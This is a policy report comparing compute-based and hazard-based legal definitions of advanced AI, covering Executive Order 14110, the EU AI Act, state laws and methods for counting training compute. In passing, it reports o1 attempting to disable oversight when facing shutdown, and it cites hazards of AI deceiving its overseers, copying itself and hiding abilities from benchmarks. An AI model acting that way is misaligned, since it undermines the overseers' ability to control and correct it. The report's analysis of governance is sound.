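# Defining advanced AI in law and company policy: by compute and test scores, or by the hazard

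## What a definition of advanced AI has to do

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have written rules that apply only to the most capable AI systems. These include parts of the European Union's AI Act, laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the safety policies of the large developers. The rules may require a report to a regulator, a round of testing, tighter security or sometimes a halt, but each law or policy needs a way to decide which systems it covers. One kind of test is based on the system's general features, such as how much computation went into its training, how large it is or how well it does on general exams. Another kind is based on a specific danger, such as whether the system could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, or whether it evades the people who are supposed to control it.

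Laws and papers use different names for advanced AI systems and don't agree on what those names mean. US state laws use "frontier model", the AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and a 2023 US executive order used "dual-use foundation model". For "frontier AI" alone, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several rival criteria, among them relative capability, capability combined with risk, and training compute. It also includes the sceptical view that the term is hype that distracts from present harms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability, and sets no fixed threshold for size or compute because the frontier moves.

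A law needs a more precise definition than a research report does, because small differences in wording change which models the law covers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 27 definitions of "generative AI", 13 of "large language model" and eight of "general-purpose AI". Most of the definitions it found describe what a model produces rather than what it can do. Singapore's framework is based on the type of output, so it covers a small generative tool but not a general model that generates no content. The EU and South Korea both use training compute but set different thresholds, so a model between the two counts as a systemic-risk model in the EU but falls outside South Korea's definition.

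### Whom the rule covers, from when, and who can tell

Most obviously, a definition determines who has to comply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without a way to tell which products belong to it. Where the boundary is vague, some companies do more than the law requires, out of caution, and others unintentionally do less and face punishment. The public also suffers, from weaker protection and from lawsuits over the rule's scope.

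A definition also determines when a duty can begin. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, so a compute threshold can attach duties to the training itself, or even to the plan for it. A threshold based on measured ability cannot apply until training has produced a model to test.

Definitions also differ in who can tell whether a model meets them. A developer can easily establish how much compute it used to train a model, because it has the records, but this is much harder for anybody else. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic contacted a writer after his piece was published to tell him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The writer had needed the company to settle the point. By contrast, even the developer may not know whether a model has a dangerous ability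 until specialists have tested it, and two careful teams may interpret the results differently.

### The technical terms

The AI models these rules concern are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text or other data from an enormous collection. Post-training then makes the model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the main component of post-training, reinforcement learning, as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

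Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Here FLOP refers to a total, though the same letters often stand for a speed elsewhere. Deciding which operations to count is harder than it looks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that compute has grown because developers have increased both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so all three tend to rise together. The most common number in US texts is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform that many at full theoretical speed, which real training runs do not reach.

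A model also uses compute each time it answers a question, and it can often answer better if it uses more. This is called inference compute, and it is additional to the training total.

A benchmark is a standardized, scored set of tasks or questions. One of the best known, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports MMLU scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

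### Two kinds of definition

This report calls a definition *intrinsic* if it identifies systems by a trait of the system or of how it was made, such as compute, parameter count or a general test score. It calls a definition *problem-relative* if it identifies systems by a named hazard they could cause or a named behaviour they show. Both labels are shorthand, and neither comes from a statute. The Institute for Law and AI paper divides the same contrast more finely, into five elements that a drafter can use alone or together.

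| Element | What it looks at | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs | What went into the model | Training compute, parameter count, size or type of dataset | Intrinsic |
| Capabilities | What the model can do | Performance on general benchmarks; skill in one dangerous domain | Intrinsic if the ability is general, problem-relative if it is the hazard |
| Risk | What harm the model could do | Skill at tasks that pose a serious risk to security | Problem-relative |
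| Epistemic elements | How well regulators understand the model | A category for models with unfamiliar abilities | Neither |
| Deployment context | Who uses the model, and how many | Number of registered users | Neither |

The last two rows do not fit the division because they do not describe the model. An epistemic element separates well-understood models from poorly understood ones. US chemical law already works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and any substance not on it is "new" and needs a licence. Under such a rule, an AI model would leave the category once regulators knew it well enough, even if the model itself had not changed. The rule is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what counts as known, and drafters tend to use a proxy instead. The paper interprets the 10^26 figure partly as a proxy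 of this kind, because the strongest models of the time had used 5×10^25 operations or fewer and a model above the line would have been unfamiliar.

Deployment context matters because some harms grow with the number of users, and because a model for the military raises different concerns from one that anyone can use in a browser. But context is seldom informative enough to define advanced AI by itself. The AI Act treats the number of users as one factor among several.

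The capabilities row causes confusion because a benchmark can fall on either side. A general score is a trait of the model, like its size. Examples are MMLU and the Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI, an aggregate measure of what language models can do. A 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed in a different version, used general benchmarks this way. The draft covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Although this test concerns capability, it is an intrinsic definition because it doesn't refer to weapons or attacks.

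Other tests measure one hazard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of novices who carry out a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The test measures how much the model changes their rate of success. Such a score is useful mainly for putting a problem-relative definition into practice, because it turns "could help a novice make a biological weapon" into something a tester can observe. When a draft refers to "benchmarks" or "evaluations", it therefore matters what they measure. Brundage and colleagues note that a system built on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks, and their own definition leaves such systems out.

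### A chain of proxies

Laws that set a compute threshold generally use compute as a proxy, something measured in place of what lawmakers care about. Compute stands in for capability, because models have tended to become more capable as developers use more compute on them. Capability in turn stands in for risk, because a more capable model can do more harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and compute a very imperfect one, because compute is one step further removed.

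Each link can fail. The first, from training compute to ability, weakens when developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation, and by the end of 2026 it had weakened a great deal. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The link also weakens when a model gains ability by computing for longer while in use, which a training total does not count. The second link can fail because general ability is not the ability to do a particular kind of damage. A model may be excellent at most tasks and still be no help to someone planning a poisoning. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people start aiming at it, is a further problem, because a developer with a reason to stay under a threshold will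 look for ways to build the same model beneath it.

The Institute for Law and AI paper argues that measurement becomes less reliable as a definition moves from proxies towards risk itself. Developers can count operations, but capability is notoriously difficult to capture in a benchmark, and risk is harder still to measure because it depends on who gets hold of the model and what else they need. Brundage and colleagues add that imperfect proxies are easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for the companies they apply to, which helps to explain their popularity with regulators.

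A poor proxy causes two kinds of error. *Over-inclusion* means catching systems that do not pose the problem, and *under-inclusion* means missing systems that do. Suppose lawmakers are worried only about AI that helps people make dangerous viruses, and they write a rule covering every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Model A, trained with 2×10^26 operations, translates between two hundred languages and cannot help with virology. Model B, trained on viral genomes with 5×10^23 operations, can propose changes that would make a virus spread more easily. The rule catches Model A, which is over-inclusion, and misses Model B, which is under-inclusion.

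Changing the compute threshold does not help. A threshold of 10^23 covers B, but it also covers A and a great many harmless chatbots. A threshold of 3×10^26 covers neither model. Any threshold low enough to cover B also covers A, because A used more compute even though B is more dangerous. A problem-relative definition would classify both models correctly, provided the test behind it worked. If the testers relied on written questions about virology, the definition would miss B, which would score zero because it produces genetic sequences rather than prose.

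A definition can be over-inclusive or under-inclusive only relative to a named problem. If the target is just "models trained with more than 10^26 operations", a compute threshold set at that number classifies every model correctly. People also weigh the two errors differently. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models come nowhere near catastrophe, and says it blurs the distinction that justified an exceptional regime. Someone who mainly fears a single very bad event will accept a lot of over-inclusion to avoid missing one dangerous model.

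### A first case: Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. A new order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, and a 2026 order created a different category, "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The 2023 order remains instructive because it defined the same term twice, once by compute and once by hazard.

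The main definition of a "dual-use foundation model" has an intrinsic part and a problem-relative part, and a model had to satisfy both. On the intrinsic side, the model had to come from training on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), apply across a wide range of contexts, and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". On the problem-relative side, it had to show high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples:

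- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as" introduce the list, so other serious risks could count. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to show the dangerous performance. Safeguards in the version customers received did not exempt a model.

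This was hard to apply on the day of signing. There was no agreed measure of "high levels of performance" at such tasks, and the same order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. The order also placed reporting duties on companies that were only planning such a model and had nothing to test yet. For these reasons, it required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the reporting duty. Until the Secretary did so, the duty covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences such as DNA.

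The second number, a thousand times lower than the first, is meant to prevent misses like Model B. It is still an intrinsic test because it is based on inputs, but the type of data roughly indicates one hazard.

The two definitions disagree about the invented models A and B. Model A, the translator, meets the placeholder but fails the main definition because it is good at nothing dangerous. Model B meets the placeholder through the lower compute threshold. It poses almost exactly the first hazard on the list, but it fails the main definition because virus genomes are not broad data (and, if B has only a few billion parameters, because it is also too small). A third model, C, is a chatbot with a hundred billion parameters, trained with 5×10^25 operations, that can coach an amateur through making a nerve agent. Only the main definition covers it. Model D is a hacking assistant with eight billion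 parameters that learned from a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation that takes little compute. Both definitions miss it, because it used too little compute to meet the placeholder and has too few parameters to meet the main definition, however well it hacks.

Maldonado reports that no model on the market had crossed the placeholder's general line of 10^26 when the order appeared, and that the first to do so was Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Every general-purpose model the public could use while the order was in force was therefore below the compute line, though any of them might have met the main definition if it performed well enough at the listed tasks. The line could still apply to models not yet released, because the duty also covered training in progress and plans.

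Elsewhere the order combined the two styles. One provision directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations that would make US cloud companies report when a foreign customer trained a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the Secretary determined otherwise, a model had those capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster in a single data center with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. No one would have had to check whether the model could hack anything. A foreign customer who produced an identical model by splitting the training run between two smaller sites would have fallen outside the provision.

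The main reporting duty combined compute and hazards more effectively. For the time being, compute determined which companies had to report, and hazards determined much of what they had to report. Companies had to report the results of any adversarial testing they had done on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

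## Choosing a kind of definition to fit the duty it triggers

Executive Order 14110 used compute to decide which companies had to report. This was defensible because reporting was the main consequence of crossing the threshold. If the order had made it a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold would have been much harder to justify. A drafter therefore has to decide what the law will require of covered systems before choosing how to define them.

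*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group that advised the state, recommends starting with a threshold that matches the aim of the rule. A rule meant to protect young companies can use headcount or revenue, one meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous skill can use a test of that skill, and one meant to address disruption from very wide adoption can use the number of users. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a crude proxy should trigger only light and provisional duties, and that burdensome or final ones need a measure closer to the risk. They would also raise the threshold as the duty becomes stricter, so that the strictest duties apply to the fewest models.

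### Five duties

For each duty, the drafter needs to know when a company must be able to tell whether the law covers it, and what the consequences of a mistake would be.

Notifying a government is the lightest duty and has the earliest deadline. A regulator that wants to know about a model before it exists needs a test that works on a plan. Compute suits this duty well because developers budget for it in advance. The AI Act gives providers two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. If the rule catches a harmless model, the company loses some staff time. Missing a dangerous model is worse because the government doesn't know it exists, though someone may still find out later.

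A safety framework is a published document in which a company explains how it will assess and control severe risks. It usually applies to the company's work as a whole, so the company needs to know months ahead whether the rule covers it, and the answer should not change with every test result. Compute and revenue are both suitable triggers because a company can predict them. An over-inclusive rule makes small firms write and honour promises about dangers their models do not pose. The burden is lighter for large developers because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, companies already produce much of the information that transparency rules would make them publish. An under-inclusive rule leaves the public with no commitments to hold a capable developer to.

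Testing before release has a later deadline, since the developer doesn't need to know whether the duty applies until the model is finished. A hazard-based definition is possible at that point, but it is circular, because the company has to test the model for the hazard to find out whether it has to test the model. Somebody must therefore either run a cheaper preliminary test or use a proxy. Mistakes also have worse consequences than they do with paperwork, since specialists may spend weeks testing a harmless model, or a dangerous one may reach the public untested.

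The US government has nevertheless tried a hazard-based trigger. Under the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, a model is classed as a "covered frontier model" based on its performance on a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The order gave agencies until 1 August to develop the benchmark, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported.

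Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and seems to leave the meaning to the classified process, though developers may discuss with the government whether a model is in scope. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could widen or narrow its review without public notice. Companies can tolerate this while participation is voluntary, but if releasing a covered model without review were an offence, a secret definition would leave them unable to tell whether they were breaking the law.

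Safeguards include filters that refuse dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, and protection of its parameters against theft. An unnecessary filter turns away biologists and security researchers with legitimate work, and a missing one helps an attacker, for as long as the mistake goes uncorrected. The developer can wait for test results on the finished model before deciding on filters, so a hazard test is possible and preferable for them. Protection against theft has to be in place earlier, because somebody could steal the parameters the day training ends. Compute is a reasonable basis for that precaution, provided the company can relax the protection if the model turns out to be harmless.

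A ban with criminal penalties, of the kind US legislators have proposed for superintelligence, is the hardest duty to match with a definition. People who could go to prison must be able to tell beforehand whether an act is a crime, which favours a numerical threshold. But mistakes also do the most harm under a ban, so there is a case for testing for the hazard more directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that proposes a mechanism for pausing AI development, chooses compute because, it argues, evaluations of dangerous abilities miss unknown failure modes, whereas compute is objective and lets a regulator intervene early. Evaluations would still help to adjust the threshold over time.

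The argument about unknown failures is good, but it applies equally to harmless models. When a testing rule catches a harmless model, the regulator can learn this from the test results and allow it. Under a ban, nobody may build the model, so nobody can show that it would have been harmless. Heim and Koessler's principle therefore counts against banning by compute, although they accept firmer compute-based rules where the threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies. The objection also does not apply if the legislature wants to stop all training above a certain scale, whatever the resulting model can do, because compute is then the target and not a proxy.

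One law can impose several of these duties and define the covered systems differently for each. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a comment submitted on a draft of the California report, recommends that more legislation do this. A law might require small developers to report but not to run the same evaluations as large ones. It could also lift some duties from a model that has been in use for months without materially contributing to the risk in question.

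### Comparing the tests

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares thresholds by when someone can determine the quantity, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Arnold and Bernardo add how closely a threshold tracks the risk, how easily a company can evade it, how clear it is and how well it adapts over time. Adaptation is a separate problem, but the other criteria are useful when drafting a definition, as is the cost to small developers.

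The table below starts from Heim and Koessler's first-pass ranking of eleven metrics. They rate capability evaluations as a single item, so the separation of general benchmarks from hazard tests is an inference. The entries for observed behaviour and legal certainty are also inferences, because they do not rate either.

| Test | Closeness to the harm | Measurable before training | Outside verification | Resistance to gaming | Cost to small developers | Legal certainty |
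|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Yes, as an estimate | High in principle, little in practice | High | Low | High |
| Parameter count | Low to medium | Yes | High | Medium | Low to medium | High |
| General benchmarks | Medium | No | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Medium |
| Hazard capability | Medium to high | No | Medium | Low to medium | High if everyone must test | Low to medium |
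| Observed behaviour | High if the behaviour is itself the danger | No | Low to medium | Low | High if everyone must test | Low |
| Context of use | High for some harms, low for others | Sometimes | Medium | Medium | Medium, and shared with the businesses that use AI | Medium |

Some of these entries are open to dispute, especially those on verification. Heim and Koessler rate compute highly because a cloud provider can check how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. The California report is less confident, noting that outsiders may be able to reproduce a risk evaluation, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. Both are right, but about different stages, because only the compute is visible during training, while anyone with access can rerun a test after release. In practice, regulators have done little of this checking. *Hardware-Level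 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

Compute's high rating for resistance to gaming also needs qualification, because developers can cut training compute and make up for it in other ways. Heim and Koessler reason that a developer who cuts compute, with everything else fixed, gets a weaker and so less risky model. A developer who wants a low benchmark score can train the model to do badly on that benchmark and keep the ability. Parameter counts fall in between, because pruning (removing parameters after training) shrinks a model but may not make it less capable. But *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to reach frontier ability below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing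 models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers.

An advantage of defining advanced AI by compute is that the cost of training keeps most start-ups below a high threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips for the final training run alone, more than most start-ups could afford. But they also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller companies.

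A definition based on observed behaviour provides little legal certainty because models do not behave the same way every time. In a test cited by the California report, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism 5% of the time when it was led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. A statute covering models that evade human control would have to specify whether a 5% rate in an artificial setting is enough for a model to be covered.

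### Compute as a first filter

No test in the table is both easy to apply early and close to the harm. Heim and Koessler propose using two in sequence. A compute threshold first identifies a small group of general-purpose models that might be dangerous. Their developers notify the regulator, evaluate the models and assess the risks. The results are then compared with capability thresholds to determine which safeguards the developers must keep. Some precautions can begin as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold, but the developer must be allowed to drop them if they prove unnecessary. Compute alone generally should not determine the final safeguards.

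Environmental regulation already uses this kind of sequence. In its ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds some level, and a fuller study comes only after that check. A reading above the level does not prove that a site is dangerous.

Using compute thresholds as a first screen has wide support. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, treats a compute threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and calls for a way to update it. The California report says compute thresholds should not be used alone and may work best as a low-effort first screen. *Beyond Training* also accepts them as a screen during training but notes that they do nothing to govern a model afterwards.

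Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them above the compute threshold. Five of those 20 are dangerous, as are two of the other 980. A thorough evaluation costs $200,000 per model and always gives the right answer. If the threshold is used as a filter, so that developers evaluate only the 20 models above it, they spend $4 million and find five dangerous models. Evaluating all 1,000 would cost $200 million and find all seven. Finding the other two therefore costs an extra $196 million, or $98 million each. That expense is justified if the danger is an engineered epidemic, but not if it is a slightly more convincing phishing email.

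### What happens to a model the filter misses

Under the two tests, a harmless model above the threshold can be released from its extra duties after evaluation. But dangerous models below the threshold are never evaluated, so better capability tests do not help catch them. Whether the scheme is acceptable depends on how many such models there are and whether another rule covers them.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, but say separate rules can partly cover them. Executive Order 14110 attempted this with its lower threshold for biological models. But Heim and Koessler are unsure that compute is the right measure for biology. For specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, researchers have not firmly established that more compute reliably brings more ability, and data quality matters much more than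 it does for general models. Such tools also need roughly a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. A separate rule for biological models would probably have to use the hazard itself, or the kind of data, instead of a smaller compute figure. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that audits use one threshold for general ability and others for specific risks, and cover any system that meets at least one.

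Separate rules of this kind would cover Model B, the hypothetical virus model from the previous section, but not Model C, the general chatbot that can coach an amateur through making a nerve agent, because Model C is not specialised. Model D, the small hacking assistant distilled from a larger model, would need a separate rule for cyber tools. Arnold and Bernardo's advice on models derived from other models is more useful here, because it varies with the duty. If a rule only requires paperwork, one filing can cover several similar models. A rule meant to prevent a specific use or risk may have to cover distilled versions too, or developers will get around it.

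Compute thresholds came under political attack in 2024, when Governor Newsom questioned whether California should regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* was the most direct reply. It defends thresholds as a way to catch "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models do not yet have but may soon acquire. The most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so the article argues that new dangers would probably appear in the largest models first. Regulators could require tests on those models and raise the threshold if they found nothing. The article concedes that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a threshold misses, but argues that thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk would ruin many start-ups. It adds that other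 filters, such as the number of users or demonstrated impact, track performance less well, and that many of them can be measured only after release.

This is a good defence of using some filter, and its argument about cost still holds. Its case for compute in particular depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the largest models, which is less secure now that some models that advanced the frontier have stayed below 10^26 operations. The article partly anticipates this problem. It suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering questions, or adding a clause for models as capable as those above the threshold, though it admits that the clause would be a fudge. It deliberately leaves aside the later spread of these abilities to smaller models. By then the danger has already appeared, and a threshold designed to find the first dangerous model may miss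 the smaller ones that follow.

Heim and Koessler also answer Sara Hooker, whose 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds argues that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that such thresholds may soon be obsolete. They accept that the proxy is crude, but say she overlooks the threshold's purpose, which is to select models for further testing. This is a fair answer to complaints about over-inclusion, which later tests can correct. It is a weaker answer to complaints about under-inclusion, because a crude filter is useful only if it passes on nearly all the models that those tests are meant to examine.

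### Rules that depend on how a system is used

Some US state laws don't need to define advanced AI because they regulate decisions instead of models. Colorado's governor signed one in May 2026. It replaced an earlier statute on "high-risk" systems and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

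Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps somebody make a decision about an individual. The law covers this technology when somebody uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Consequential decisions concern access to education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services, or terms that could effectively deny that access. To influence a decision materially, the output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

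Under this definition, a small program that ranks job applicants falls within the law even if it was trained on a laptop. One of the world's most powerful chatbots can fall outside it, because the statute excludes systems that answer questions in ordinary language if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. The same model might be covered at a company that uses it to score loan applications but not at one that uses it to draft newsletters.

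The duties suit the definition because none of them has to be met before training, and the business knows what it is using the system for. It must tell people that it is using the technology, explain the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and give them a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. Heim and Koessler say compute thresholds will usually make no sense for harms such as discrimination in hiring, which depend heavily on how people apply a model. Enforcement may still be difficult, because each business has to judge for itself whether an output materially influenced a decision. The California report warns of this problem, citing an earlier AI policy in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope and many did not comply.

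A rule based on how AI is used cannot replace a definition of advanced AI. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen is not making a consequential decision about a consumer, and would ignore a duty to post a notice. A rule against such misuse has to apply to the developer, who can test the model and restrict it before a criminal gets access. Use-based rules also come too late for dangers that arise before anyone outside the company uses the model, such as theft of its parameters. Their remedies work only if someone can correct the harm afterwards, as a lender can by reconsidering a refused loan, which is not possible after an epidemic.

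Maldonado therefore treats the two kinds of law as separate layers, and groups Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decisions with Colorado's law. She wants frontier laws to stay focused on exceptional dangers, so that "frontier" does not become a label for every worry about AI.

The distinction could also soon affect which state laws survive. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. States could still regulate how people use AI but not how developers build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the restriction would last three years and apply to state laws that specifically regulate model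 development. If Congress enacted the draft unchanged, Colorado's statute would probably survive, but state laws that impose safety duties on developers of frontier models would be at risk.

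## Counting training compute and setting the number

To apply a compute threshold, someone has to calculate a model's total training compute, and two competent engineers may get different totals. The arithmetic is easy, so most disputes are about what to include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The estimates people quote usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out trial runs and all later work on the model.

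### Two ways to estimate the total

The first method uses the size of the model and the amount of data. For a language model of the usual design,

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word.

The 6 comes from counting the operations that involve one parameter when the model trains on one token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction by multiplying the parameter by an incoming number and adding the result to a running sum, which is two operations. The training program then compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the network. This backward pass takes two operations to find how the parameter should change and two more to carry the error to the previous layer. The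 program also has to update the parameters, but it does so only once per large batch of tokens, so this hardly affects the total. A model that only reads or writes text, without learning from it, performs just the forward pass and uses about 2 × N operations per token.

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its non-binding guidelines on how it will enforce the AI Act. The formula leaves out the computation used to compare each token with the others in the same passage. For a model with an internal width of 8,000 numbers, this computation adds about a twelfth to the total when passages are 8,000 tokens long. At 128,000 tokens, it exceeds everything the formula counts. The Commission's safeguard against this error is weak. The Commission only checks that the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the passage length, which is true of any model with a billion parameters.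 The 2020 paper it cites uses a far stricter test, comparing passage length with the model's width. Developers have usually done most of their pretraining on shorter passages, so the error is normally modest.

The second method uses the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Chips run below their theoretical peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data, and utilisation is the share of that peak they achieve. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s, or 7.2×10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak of 3×10^14 operations per second for each chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, training took about 1.1×10^23 operations.

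This method works for any model design, and a developer's records contain the hours. But utilisation is often a guess, and the chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Many chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic but uses the 16-bit peak may report about half the true figure.

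The two methods should roughly agree, but they don't always. The Commission also lists a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on the newer H100s, and calculates 6.5×10^23 operations from the hardware. To reach that total under the first formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the list. More probably, the chips ran well below the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumed, or did work that the formula leaves out.

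### Three models from 2024

Meta released Llama 3 70B in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 405B that July, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December. They are old models now, but their developers published both the sizes and the token counts, so anyone can do the sums:

- Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24
- Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) = 3.8×10^25
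- DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, with 14.8 trillion tokens: 6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) = 3.3×10^24

The Commission treats 10^23 training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25, and the US state laws begin at 10^26.

| Model | Training compute | 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
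| Llama 3 70B | 6.3×10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | Above | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | Above | Below | Below |

Meta would have had to train the 405-billion-parameter model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. As a check, 16,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation would need about 69 days to perform 3.8×10^25 operations.

### Why parameter counts mislead

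DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of many smaller networks called experts, and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts' parameters take up memory but are not used for that token. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula gives 6.0×10^25, which is eighteen times too high and wrongly places the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission's version of the formula makes this mistake easy because it defines the size of the model as its total number of parameters, although the Commission limits that version to dense models, which use every parameter on every token. For other models, a developer can multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

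DeepSeek-V3 has the most total parameters of the three models but took the least compute to train. A rule covering models with more than 500 billion parameters would apply only to DeepSeek-V3.

Parameter count can also mislead about the training compute of dense models, because developers train them on very different amounts of data. On the Commission's list, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5×10^22 floating-point operations. Another with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3×10^23, so only the smaller model is above 10^23. A recital of the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) treats a billion parameters as a mark of generality, but the Commission chose compute for its own criterion, partly because compute combines size and data.

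Parameter counts have the advantage that anyone with a copy of the model can check them. But a definition that uses them has to specify whether it means total parameters or parameters active per token. Executive Order 14110 said "tens of billions of parameters" without specifying which, so a model with 100 billion total parameters and 5 billion active could have fallen on either side of the threshold.

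### What the total includes

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Leaving out the other stages made little difference then. Developers have since moved more of the compute into those stages, so a rule now has to specify which of them count.

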